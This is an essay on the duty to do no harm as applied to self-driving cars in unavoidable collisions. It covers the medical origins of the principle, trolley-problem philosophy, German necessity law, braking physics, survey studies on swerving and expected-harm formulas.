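# Non-maleficence in autonomous driving: avoiding harm when every available option causes some harm

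## What "do no harm" asks of a car that cannot avoid a collision

Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. The term comes from medical ethics, where students learn the duty as *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm". Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, meaning cars that do all the driving themselves, at least on some roads and in some conditions, with no human ready to take over.

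The duty to do no harm usually requires a self-driving car to avoid hitting anyone. But if every path still open to the car would injure someone, a rule against injuring people forbids them all and gives no basis for choosing among them. A human driver in that position reacts in a fraction of a second, and other people judge the reaction afterwards, if at all. A self-driving car runs software that people wrote and tested long before, so those people have to decide in advance what the duty requires when no option fully satisfies it. If they leave this case out of the code, the car's ordinary driving rules will determine what it does.

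### The medical principle

The idea behind "first, do no harm" comes from the Hippocratic work *Of the Epidemics*, according to Harvard Health's *First, do no harm*, and not from the Hippocratic Oath, as many people believe. A loose translation of the Greek line, which accompanies a piece by the physician LeCroy, reads "to help, or at least do no harm", and nothing in the Greek corresponds to "first". It is uncertain how old the Latin phrase is. The pharmacologist Cedric Smith found no citation before about 1860, but Morris, in *Do no harm*, found medical writers quoting it half a century earlier. *Medical Maxims*, a note from 1874, credits the French physician Chomel with an explicit ranking, in which a doctor should first avoid doing harm and second try to do good.

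Taken literally, "do no harm" would stop hospitals from treating patients. Longo and Armitage (2025), in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*, point out that almost every medical intervention carries some risk, so the only way to be sure of doing no harm is to do nothing. Both are oncologists, and most of their patients would die without treatments that are sometimes fatal. Similarly, a transport company could follow the rule perfectly by never letting a car leave the depot. But while a surgeon can stop operating, a car travelling at 50 km/h will hit whatever is in front of it if its software does nothing.

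Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave the principle its modern form in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Beneficence is the duty to do good to others, which includes preventing harm that comes from elsewhere. The Belmont Report of 1978, the founding document of American research ethics, listed "do not harm" as a rule under beneficence, as White (2020) recounts in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* explains that Beauchamp and Childress separate the two chiefly because non-maleficence requires people to refrain from something, while beneficence requires them to act.

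The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes rules of non-maleficence as prohibitions that people must follow impartially and that supply moral reasons for legal bans. Rules of beneficence, by contrast, make positive demands, allow some partiality, and rarely justify punishing a person who falls short.

Beauchamp and Childress deny that avoiding harm always comes first. Beauchamp observes that a needle in a blood donor's arm is a harm, but saving a life by transfusion plainly justifies it. Followers of their method therefore give each principle equal weight at the outset, then judge which matters more in each case. *Teaching seven principles for public health ethics* adopts this approach for public health. The definition in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* (2021) is similarly flexible, since it prohibits causing harm to others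 "in the absence of justifying circumstances". Much of the argument about self-driving cars concerns what could count as such a circumstance on a road.

### First among eight principles

The European Commission asked fourteen experts in ethics, law, philosophy and vehicle automation to advise it on driverless transport. Their report, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, rests on eight principles:

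1. non-maleficence
2. beneficence
3. dignity
4. personal autonomy
5. responsibility
6. justice
7. solidarity
8. inclusive deliberation

Here non-maleficence takes priority, at least over doing good. The group wrote that the technology should contribute to people's welfare only "as long as this is consistent with the principle of non-maleficence", so cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for more injuries. The group also said that automated vehicles must not raise the risk of harm to road users above that of manual driving, a version of the principle that regulators could try to measure.

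That comparison covers whole car models over long periods, so it doesn't help much with one car and one pedestrian, where the other principles conflict. Under the principle of dignity, a person's fundamental rights, including the right to life, must not be sacrificed for other social goods. Under the principle of justice, developers should reduce the gap in exposure to harm between, say, cyclists and people inside cars. Bonnefon and colleagues accepted that such conflicts would arise and that no mechanical procedure could resolve them, so they included inclusive deliberation, meaning discussion with the public and everyone affected, on their list.

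### How a collision becomes unavoidable

A self-driving car repeats one cycle many times a second. Cameras and other instruments collect data, and software turns the data into a picture of the car's surroundings, such as the lane, the kerb, a parked van and a person on the pavement. The software then predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. Next, the planner, the software that chooses the car's next movement, compares candidate trajectories, each a path for the next few seconds with a speed at every point, and passes one to the brakes and steering. Bonnefon and colleagues describe artificial intelligence in general in much the same order, as systems that perceive their surroundings, interpret the data and decide on the best action towards a goal.

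Every stage can fail. The van may hide the pedestrian, or the software may predict that someone about to step out will stand still. But even when nothing malfunctions, a car may not have enough room to avoid a collision.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car. The car keeps its speed for the 0.5 s it needs to react, then slows by 7 m/s every second. Its braking distance is its initial speed squared divided by twice that deceleration.

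| | From 50 km/h | From 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 6.9 m | 5.6 m |
| Distance needed to brake to a stop | 13.8 m | 8.8 m |
| Total | 20.7 m | 14.4 m |
| Result at 15 m | hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h | has already stopped |

From 50 km/h, the car has only about 8 m left for braking after it reacts. The square of its impact speed equals the square of its initial speed minus twice the deceleration times that distance, so it hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. From 40 km/h, it stops with roughly half a metre to spare. Above about 41 km/h, braking cannot prevent a collision. If the car took a full second to react at 50 km/h, it would hit the pedestrian at about 48 km/h.

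Once the pedestrian stepped out, braking could not prevent the collision because of the speed the planner had chosen before anyone was in the road. The case does not yet involve a choice between victims. The car brakes as hard as it can, and the only open question is how badly it injures the one person in front of it.

Suppose there is also a cyclist in the next lane, so that steering left would miss the pedestrian but hit the cyclist. This is what Bonnefon and colleagues call a dilemma situation, in which the car will inevitably harm at least one person or group and its behaviour will determine which.

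### The motorist, the tram driver, the bystander and the tunnel

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who could not stop in time but could still steer. There were people ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them could get out of the way. The motorist swerved and killed one person, where staying on course would have killed another. Kohler thought a court should certainly not punish the driver. But he was asking whether to blame one person after an emergency. A company writing software has months to think, and excusing the motorist does not mean that the company may program a car to make the same choice.

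In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and one on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the chosen track. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for a crime, and the judge could save them by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, one person would die and five would be saved. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman, and most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

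One explanation appeals to intention. The driver foresees a death but doesn't aim at it, and wouldn't kill the man on the track if he survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. Foot had once found this convincing, but came to prefer an explanation based on the difference between negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them. These correspond closely to non-maleficence and beneficence, and the negative duties are generally stricter. People who let strangers in a distant famine starve may well be doing wrong, but nobody thinks this is the same as sending them poisoned food.

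On this account, the tram driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one. He cannot fulfil both, and Foot concluded that "he should do the least injury he can". The judge has a positive duty to rescue the hostages and a negative duty not to kill an innocent man, so the greater number on one side does not decide the case. Foot did not equate the distinction between negative and positive duties with the one between acting and not acting. For example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, though he has done nothing.

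In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch to send the trolley onto the track with one man. A driver who fails to turn kills five people, Thomson wrote, even though he does it by "just sitting there, doing nothing", but a bystander who leaves the switch alone only lets them die. The bystander therefore has a negative duty to the one and only a positive duty to the five, as the judge does, so Foot's account would seem to forbid throwing the switch. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw it, and took this as a serious problem for Foot. She later decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, a reversal that *Thomson's Trolley Problem* describes and disputes.

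The philosopher Jason Millar brought the question to self-driving cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A car is carrying you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs out and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. With one life on each side, choosing "the least injury" doesn't settle what the car should do. Millar's main concern was who should choose. He compared the decision to end-of-life choices, which doctors may not impose on patients, and argued that designers who fix the outcome for every occupant are paternalistic in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an occupant who prefers that the car keep going also decides for the child, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy decides for one person.

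### Driver or bystander?

A car heading for a pedestrian looks much more like Foot's driver than Thomson's bystander, because the car itself will cause the injury. It will hit the pedestrian if it holds its lane and the cyclist if it swerves, so the negative duty not to injure one conflicts with the negative duty not to injure the other. Thomson also noted that the trolley company has made its driver responsible for the safety of the passengers and anyone else the trolley might hit, whereas the bystander just happens to be there. A company that puts a driverless car on the road has chosen to do so, which makes its position more like the driver's than the bystander's.

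But sometimes the danger comes from something other than the car. A lorry might run a red light towards five people on a crossing while a self-driving car waits at the side. The car could pull forward and block the lorry, but this would injure its own occupant. If it stays put, it hits no one. This car is in the bystander's position, with a positive duty to the five and a negative duty to the person on board. Whether a car is in that position therefore depends on whether its own motion is the threat, and the same software may have to handle both cases.

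Even in the simple case of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the comparison with the tram driver is debatable, because the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned. It is also debatable whether a machine that keeps to its lane can be said to omit anything, or whether the people who programmed it had already acted toward both the pedestrian and the cyclist long before.

It also matters who caused the danger. Thomson imagined a surgeon who has carelessly given five patients a drug that destroyed their organs. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them, even though he would then have killed one person instead of five. Having caused a danger does not entitle him to pass it on to somebody else. The tram driver is different because he has not yet done any part of either killing. A car that arrived at 50 km/h, when it could have stopped from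 40, is partly in each position, because it has not yet hit anyone but its speed has already made a collision unavoidable.

Philosophers, lawmakers and engineers have drawn six conclusions about what non-maleficence requires here. Some hold that the car must not steer harm onto anyone, even to spare a larger number of people. Others want it to cause the least total harm, whoever suffers it. A third group wants the car to protect the people who did not create the danger. Some lawyers and engineers consider the whole drive rather than its last second, and want the car to show everyone the care that the law already expects of a driver. A fifth view is that each manoeuvre divides risk among road users, and that the car should divide it fairly. A sixth is that the fleet as a whole must do no more harm than human drivers would have done on the same roads.

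## The view that the car must not steer harm onto anyone

On this view, a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a collision should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can. It may swerve into empty space, but not towards a person who would otherwise have been safe, even to spare several people ahead. So if a pedestrian steps into its path and a cyclist is in the next lane, the car should brake in its lane, even though it will still hit the pedestrian at a reduced speed.

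The view rests on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, then "do no harm" still provides an instruction when every option injures someone, which is that the car must not injure a person who was not already in danger.

### Why doing harm is harder to justify

In *The New Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard uses two cases to isolate the distinction. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches hospital soon. In Push, a boulder blocks the road, and the only way to clear it is to roll it down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get out of the way. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In both cases Bob survives only if Victor dies, yet it seems wrong for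 Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on. Woollard asks people who think Bob may do anything to save himself to lower the stakes until he faces a loss that would excuse him from stopping the boulder but would not excuse him for pushing it.

The explanation depends on what it takes for a body, or anything else, to belong to someone. Pushing the boulder starts an unbroken chain of events from Bob's behaviour to Victor's body. Woollard calls this causal imposition: one person's conduct intrudes on what belongs to another, against the other's wishes. When Bob drives past, his only connection with the death is that his car was not in the way. A rule requiring him to stop would put his own body and car at Victor's service, which is normative imposition. A laptop hardly belongs to its owner if anyone may use it at will, or if she must type up strangers' work on it whenever that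 helps them more than it burdens her. Owning one's body therefore requires both a constraint on other people's doing harm and a permission to allow some harm oneself. Neither is absolute, and a person caught up in an emergency may have to make substantial sacrifices.

That account is based on both the victim and the agent. Foot in 1967 and Warren Quinn in 1989 considered only the victim, and held that a right against interference is stronger than a right to aid. This difference will matter once the agent is a machine, because a machine may lack whatever gives agents permission to stand by.

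Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, apply the distinction to driving. They want a car's software to separate people "involved" in an impending crash from people who are "uninvolved", and to bar the car from driving onto a pavement or into a roadside café to protect its occupants or other traffic. They base their argument on John Harris's survival lottery, a 1975 thought experiment in which everyone in a society holds a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer draws the number of a healthy person, whom doctors kill for their organs. Fewer people die under this scheme, and everybody's own chance of a long life improves, but most people still find it unacceptable. A car that steered into someone on the pavement because that would do less harm would follow the same logic. Hübner and White still think the car should minimise harm among the people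 already involved.

German criminal law supports a similar conclusion. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, a person may ward off an imminent danger at someone else's expense only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. A climber may pull down a mountain hut if that is the only way to survive. The background to this rule is a maxim from Roman private law, *casum sentit dominus*, which leaves accidental losses with the person on whom they fall. Other people owe enough solidarity to put up with small intrusions, but not to give up their lives. Suppose a car's brakes fail, and its one occupant will survive only if the car mounts the pavement and kills someone walking there. One life does not substantially outweigh another, so neither the occupant nor a programmer acting for him has the right to shift the danger to the pedestrian. Many lawyers in this tradition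 also refuse to add lives together, so for them a second occupant would not change the result.

There are also practical reasons for the rule. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that turns has less left for braking. Hübner and White add that a fixed constraint depends less on uncertain estimates of who would suffer what, and that a car that never swerves into the next lane is easier for other drivers to predict and for investigators to understand afterwards. These reasons for a simple rule would be just as strong if doing harm and allowing it were morally the same.

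### A car that stays on course still hits someone

If a car holds its lane and runs over a pedestrian, it seems odd to say that it allowed her to be hurt. Hübner and White concede that Foot might well treat the car like her tram driver, who had a negative duty not to injure the people on either track and could do no better than cause the least injury.

One of Woollard's own examples strengthens the objection. A car skids towards a pedestrian, and the driver is too distracted or scared to turn the wheel. The driver has not moved, but we would still treat this as doing harm, because people regard a car as an extension of its driver's body.

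The view is even harder to defend for a programmer than for a driver. A driver who freezes in fear fails to act, but a programmer who writes "brake in lane" has written an instruction, just as one who writes "swerve" has. If choosing either instruction is an action, nobody at the company can claim that they merely let the pedestrian die.

Hübner and White suggest that the designer resembles Thomson's bystander at the switch more than Foot's driver, so that sparing the pedestrian would count as aid and hitting the cyclist as interference. The comparison is not very convincing, since the designer helped put the car on the road.

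Their alternative replaces the distinction between acts and omissions with a comparison of what each person can claim. It draws on a 1976 paper in which Thomson imagined five railway workmen on the main track, who knew the place was dangerous and were paid more for it. A picnicker was on the side track, where the mayor had invited him to lunch with a guarantee of safety. Thomson argued that if the mayor is at the switch, the picnicker has the stronger claim on him, and he should let the five die. A customer at a café table is in much the same position, since she expects to be safe, never chose to enter traffic and gets no benefit from the car.

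The café customer is protected under both definitions of "uninvolved", but the cyclist is protected under only one. If the word means that nothing would have hit her had the car kept straight on, she is uninvolved and the car may not swerve into her. If it means that she never accepted the risks of traffic, she is involved, because she accepted them by riding on the road, and the car may weigh harm to her against harm to the people ahead. Hübner and White deliberately leave the choice open, although a planner would most need a definition for collisions between road users.

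Quinn's work suggests another reply. He imagined someone on a train to rescue five people from imminent death, with one person on the track ahead. The rescuer can stop the train, but the five will then die before he reaches them. Quinn held that a rescuer who lets the train roll on does harm, even though he never moves, because he controls the train and wants it to go forward to save the five. A car under full braking is different because nobody wants it to go forward, and its designers want it to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

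Woollard doubts that control and intention matter so much. Suppose someone sees a log rolling towards an enemy and could stop it with a large stone, but leaves it alone because he wants the enemy hurt. He may be acting badly, but he seems to allow the harm rather than do it. The driver in the skid does harm without intending to. So the designers cannot clear themselves just by pointing out that they never meant the car to hit the pedestrian.

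A narrower defence of this view is that the pedestrian has a right that the car stop moving towards her, and full braking respects that right as far as physically possible. All she could demand beyond this is that the car steer into the cyclist, and a right not to be run over does not obviously include a right to have somebody else run over. So the constraint on doing harm may protect both people without permitting the car to hit the cyclist instead of her. This seems persuasive when there is one life on each side, but much less so when five people are ahead, because the lone workman on the side track in Foot's tram case could make the same argument, and most people think the driver should turn towards him anyway.

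### What counts as staying on course

The view also needs a way to tell which option is the default. In the 1970s, the German jurist Harro Otto devised a case in which a careless pedestrian steps in front of a car while a motorcyclist follows too closely behind. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist crashes into it and dies, and if it does not, the pedestrian dies. Braking is an act, so a rule that ranked omissions above acts, taken literally, would have the car run the pedestrian over. Lawyers who accept the general ranking have tried to avoid this result by redescribing the duties, for example by treating "maintain your speed" as something the driver actively does. But if rewording a duty can reverse the answer, the wording cannot be what makes the answer right. An alternative is that both people were in the same danger from the start and neither has the better claim, so the car should draw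 lots.

Physical direction is no better a guide. Suppose a car's brakes have failed near an emergency lane built for stopping such cars, where two children are playing in the sand. The car's occupant will die unless it turns in. A defender of the maxim about accidental losses might say that the danger had fallen on the occupant and must stay there. But because the lane is meant for cars without brakes, one can argue from the same body of law that the children were in the path of the danger all along, and that the car may therefore turn in and kill them. Few people will like that conclusion, but the argument shows that "the path the car was on" depends partly on conventions about where cars go when something has gone wrong.

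Lane markings are a convention of this kind. They let a cyclist assume that a car in trouble beside her will stop in its own lane or hit something there. The most defensible form of the rule is therefore "brake, and keep to the path that others can expect". This handles Otto's case better than "do nothing", since a pedestrian can expect a car to brake for her. It differs from the view's original rule because it protects the cyclist on the grounds that she relied on the lane, so it would not protect her on a road where nobody could rely on lanes.

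### Whether the constraint applies to a machine

Lightning that strikes a walker does not infringe her rights. If a self-driving car is more like the weather than like a driver, perhaps the constraint on doing harm does not apply to it.

Woollard sets out a 2017 argument by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that comes close to this position. They describe a continuum from people's intentional acts to earthquakes, and place autonomous machines nearer the earthquakes. They argue that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which requires a belief, a desire or some similar attitude. Such attitudes require conscious experience, which machines lack, at least for the immediate future. A machine therefore cannot deserve praise or blame, and its behaviour can be good or bad only in its results. So the best world is one in which machines always produce the best available result. In that world, a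 car would swerve whenever swerving lowered the expected harm.

Talbot and his co-authors accept that designing a machine to kill someone is hardly less wrong than killing that person directly, so the constraint still applies to the car's designer. However, they also argue that under certain kinds of uncertainty a designer may build a machine that maximises good results. Their argument is about people who deliberately program a machine to violate rights. As Woollard notes, it is unclear what they would say about a programmer who only fails to stop a machine from violating them.

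Christian List argues that a self-driving car could have beliefs and make moral judgments in the same sense that a corporation can. If so, the constraint against steering harm onto anyone would apply to the car itself. Sven Nyholm holds that if humans can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, its behaviour is part of a collaboration that those humans supervise and are responsible for.

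Woollard thinks the question can be settled without a theory of machine minds. A driver counts as doing what an ordinary car does, probably in part because of a convention too familiar to notice. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a shorter piece for general readers, Woollard observes that driverless cars have no settled convention yet. Society could create one by counting the maker, the owner or the user as doing what the car does, or by treating the car itself as an agent for this purpose while believing that it is not one. A person's claim over her own body is a reason to extend the constraint in this way, and extending it takes nothing from anyone else's body.

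The constraint applies to self-driving cars in at least some cases. In Hospital Driverless Car, a car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a very narrow road and cannot go round a pedestrian trapped in front of it. If it stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard takes it as obvious that the car must stop, just as a human driver would have to, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm. The case is sharper with two dying patients in the car, because a rule of least total harm would then require it to drive over the pedestrian.

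Hospital Driverless Car is strong evidence that some constraint on doing harm must remain, but it gives little support to the rule that a car should stay in its lane when it cannot stop in time, because the forbidden option in that case is to carry straight on. If carrying on counts as doing harm there, it presumably also counts as doing harm to the pedestrian who steps out at 15 m. A defender of the lane rule has to argue instead that braking respects the pedestrian's right as far as anyone can, or that the cyclist is relying on the car to stay in its lane.

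### An empty car that could intervene

The other half of the distinction, the permission to allow harm, is harder to defend when the agent is a machine. Geoff Keeling (2020) describes a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car could brake and let the motorcyclist slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, who would die while the pedestrians escaped unhurt. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding.

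Woollard asks who would bear the demand if the car were empty. A human driver could object that meeting the demand would mean using his body for other people's benefit. An empty car has no body in the relevant sense. Even if it had rights, as a university does, they would exist to serve people, and it is hard to see who would benefit from a car's right to do nothing while a crowd dies.

The programmers have little reason to complain, because they must already write some instruction for such situations, and writing "accelerate" demands no more of them as agents than writing "brake". They could fairly object if the law might later treat them as killers, or if the manoeuvre were so hard to program that the car would misbehave in other situations. If those problems were solved and people generally agreed that intervening is permissible, regulators could require cars to minimise traffic deaths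 as a condition of using the road, and neither programmers nor owners would have much ground to call this excessive. Owners have some claim to keep their property out of other people's emergencies, but it is much weaker than their claim to their own bodies.

The argument removes Keeling's particular reason for allowing the car not to intervene. It leaves open whether the car may kill the motorcyclist, a question Woollard deliberately puts aside. The constraint on doing harm protects the motorcyclist's body whether or not anyone is in the car.

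A case from the researchers Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier mostly avoids that complication. An empty self-driving car is waiting at a red light. Another car is about to hit a pedestrian, and the empty car could pull forward and block it. If the empty car waits, it has done no harm to anyone. A human driver in the same place could reasonably stay put, since the other car might crush her. That reason doesn't apply to the empty car, whose owner risks only damage to the car, which an insurer can pay for.

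Blocking may still hurt the people in the other car, because the cars would collide. An absolute ban on steering harm onto anyone would therefore forbid blocking even if those people would suffer only bruises and the pedestrian would otherwise die, which seems too strict. The criminal-law version of the view gives a better answer. Section 34 would justify blocking in this case, because a life substantially outweighs a bruise, but not if the other car were travelling so fast that the impact would probably kill someone inside.

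The practical objection is more serious. The approaching driver might have braked at the last moment, or the software might have misjudged the car's path. The empty car would then have run a red light and caused a crash that would not otherwise have happened. A regulator could sensibly refuse to require blocking until cars predicted such collisions very reliably. But because this objection depends on error rates, it weakens as prediction improves, unlike a person's permission to keep her body out of danger.

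### What changes when someone is on board

If the car at the red light has an occupant, most people would say that it is too much to ask her to give herself up for the pedestrian. Woollard shares the intuition but thinks this misdescribes it, because nobody is asking the occupant to do anything. She may be asleep, and she moves only because she is inside a moving car.

A human driver is protected by a permission to refuse to put her body at a stranger's disposal, but the occupant's protection has to be a constraint against a particular way of doing harm, because her complaint is that others are using the car as a barrier with her in it. Woollard compares this to a variant of the well-known case in which someone could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path. In the variant, the person on the bridge is not heavy but sits inside a large metal sphere whose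 weight would stop the trolley. Pushing the sphere still seems objectionable, even though the person inside contributes nothing to stopping the trolley.

The same model of car, at the same light, could therefore have a duty to block when empty and a duty to stay where it is when carrying someone. Its planner would have to take into account whether anyone is on board, and pedestrians would be somewhat safer near empty cars. This position is coherent, but it is very different from "never steer harm onto anyone".

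It also does not follow that a car may protect its occupant regardless of the harm to others. In the brake-failure case, the occupant wants the car to mount the pavement, so the pedestrian is the one who can complain that harm is being imposed. Some philosophers go further and argue that people who use a car must bear the danger it creates. That would weaken the occupant's protection even in the red-light case if her own car were the threat.

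### How far to trust judgments about cases

Most of this argument relies on intuitions about imagined cases, and there is some reason to distrust them. People generally think it wrong to push a heavy person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five. Yet Joshua Greene found that a majority think it acceptable to use a switch to drop the same person onto the track through a trapdoor. It is very hard to think of a moral principle that separates the two cases. Philosophers have tried for decades without agreeing on one that fits all such cases, which suggests that people's reactions depend partly on morally irrelevant features. Dilemmas involving self-driving cars are similar enough to trolley cases that reactions to them may be unreliable in the same way. If so, it would be safer to reason from general judgments, such as that killing is worse than injuring or that people outside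 traffic deserve special protection.

The criticism weakens some parts of the view more than others. The verdict about Bob and his boulder is supported by an explanation of what it is for a body to belong to someone, which a person could accept without relying on trolley cases. Verdicts about skidding motorcyclists and people in metal spheres have less support of this kind, so they deserve less confidence. Keeling's fairly modest defence of such cases is that they can help identify which features might matter. Engineers and philosophers can then argue about those features while designing a car, without copying the verdicts into its software.

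### What people prefer when the outcome is uncertain

In trolley cases, it is certain who will die, but a car has only estimates, often poor ones. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 1,638 participants in total, on what people want a car to do when the outcome is uncertain. A press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *To crash or swerve?* (2018), gives most of the figures.

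In the first experiment, 872 participants read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can make an emergency stop in its lane, or swerve right and stop there, where it might hit a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% for some participants, while others learned that the car could not estimate it. Overall, more than 85% preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% still did when the bystander's risk was unknown.

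Some of these choices are weak evidence that people distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk of being hit was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander, but staying also minimises the expected number of people hit. The case where both risks were 50% is more informative, because participants judged staying more acceptable even though someone who cared only about the expected number of people hit would be indifferent. Meder and colleagues conclude that people treat staying and braking as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise the expected loss, although the stated probabilities shifted their preferences considerably.

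In the second experiment, 766 participants judged what the car should have done, some after learning the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome didn't affect their judgments, even when the car had hit someone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone. So a company that programs its cars to swerve should expect people to judge the policy by how the most recent swerve turned out.

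Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) measured the reluctance to swerve more precisely in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, a representative survey of 1,317 Swedes. In its scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, everyone on board dies, and if it swerves, it kills the people on a pedestrian crossing in the other lane. Each respondent faced ten such choices, with one to five people in each group. In one version everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, in another the pedestrians were jaywalking, and in a third they were children.

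Habla and colleagues used the answers to estimate how heavily people weighed each death. They also estimated a constant, which they call "aversion to swerve", for any preference for continuing that the numbers of deaths did not explain. In the version without fault, the average respondent would be torn over killing one pedestrian to save about 4.4 occupants. That number is the constant (6.21) divided by the weight of an occupant's death (1.87), plus the rate at which respondents traded occupants for pedestrians (1.05).

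| Version | Choices to continue | Occupants traded for one more pedestrian | Occupants needed to justify killing the first pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at fault | 78% | 1.05 | about 4.4 |
| Pedestrians jaywalking | 61% | 0.86 | about 2.4 |
| Pedestrians are children | 89% | 1.45 | about 5.9 |

Respondents in the first version valued one more occupant and one more pedestrian almost equally, but they would send the car at anyone on the crossing only to save more than four occupants. Only 20% of all respondents chose the smaller number of deaths every time they could. This looks like threshold deontology, the view that doing harm is wrong unless enough lives are at stake, rather than an absolute ban on harm.

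The constant may also reflect other attitudes, because in this survey swerving always killed pedestrians and continuing always killed occupants. Some respondents may have favoured people on foot, or blamed the occupants for bringing a car. The experiments by Meder and colleagues have a similar weakness, because staying on course always spared someone on the pavement, where cars do not belong. Neither design separates a reluctance to steer at someone from a wish to protect people on foot or on the pavement. However, Habla and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and others (2019) in which changing the car's default path did not affect people's decisions.

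## The view that the car should cause the least total harm

On this view, a car that will injure someone whatever it does should choose the option that does the least harm, counting everyone equally. It may steer toward a person who was in no danger if that spares enough other people. The view follows Foot's example of a tram driver who does the least injury he can. A car that stays in its lane and hits five people when it could have hit one has injured four more people than it had to. Defenders of this view don't think those extra injuries are excused by the fact that the car was already heading toward the five.

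### Adding up expected harm

A planner has only estimates of what will happen, so the quantity it minimises has to be expected harm. The transport researcher Noah Goodall gave a simple formula for it. For each trajectory, as Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, set it out, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

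expected harm of a trajectory = Σ (severity of an outcome × probability of that outcome on this trajectory)

Suppose that only deaths count and that, when the pedestrian steps out at 15 m, braking in its lane leaves the car with a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian, at a speed that kills one person in ten. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the car swerves, it has a 50% chance of hitting the cyclist in the next lane, at a higher speed that kills three in ten, which gives 0.15. The car should therefore brake in its lane, as it would under a rule against steering harm onto anyone. But if three pedestrians step out together and each faces the same danger, braking leads to 0.27 expected deaths, and the car should swerve. The two views agree in many ordinary emergencies, but disagree when braking would endanger considerably more people than swerving, or hit them at a much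 higher speed.

The probabilities are hard to estimate, but Goodall thought the severity scale posed the harder moral problem. In one of his examples, a self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which he rates as moderate. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but might avoid a crash if the bus corrects its course. Suppose a severe crash scores 10 and squeezing past fails four times in five, giving it an expected harm of 8. The car should then hit the bus if a moderate crash scores 4, but try to squeeze past if it scores 9. Physics doesn't determine that score, so someone has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

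Some engineers have adopted this view almost unchanged. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes a steering system that models the car's motion and predicts the impact speed for each option, such as hitting a pedestrian or a rigid barrier. The system then estimates the injuries and steers into the path with the least severe injuries or the fewest deaths.

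### Consent in advance

The person the car hits to spare five others can ask why she should be harmed for their sake. The best answer is that she would have agreed to a rule of causing the least total harm before she knew whether she would be the person hit or one of the five spared.

Suppose six people know that a car will one day have to kill either five of them by staying on course or the remaining one by swerving, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Each person's chance of dying is 5/6 if the car stays on course and 1/6 if it swerves. Each will want the car to swerve even if she cares only about herself, so none of them has to accept that lives can be added together.

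The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning for the distribution of goods in a society. Hübner and White set out his model, in which a person has the same chance, 1/N, of occupying each of N positions. Because the odds are equal, her expected benefit is the average benefit of all the positions. As long as N is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. So a selfish person with equal odds will make the same choice as someone who wants the greatest total benefit for the group.

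Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller applied this to cars in 2017 and added an argument for making the rule compulsory. If owners can choose between a setting that always puts the people in the car first and one that minimises total harm, each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. Even people who would accept the harm-minimising setting if others did will not want to be the only ones making sacrifices, so they will choose the selfish setting too. Everyone is then in more danger than if all cars minimised harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leads to a worse result for all, and the usual solution is a rule that binds everybody. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* replies to Gogoll and Müller, arguing that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or compulsory.

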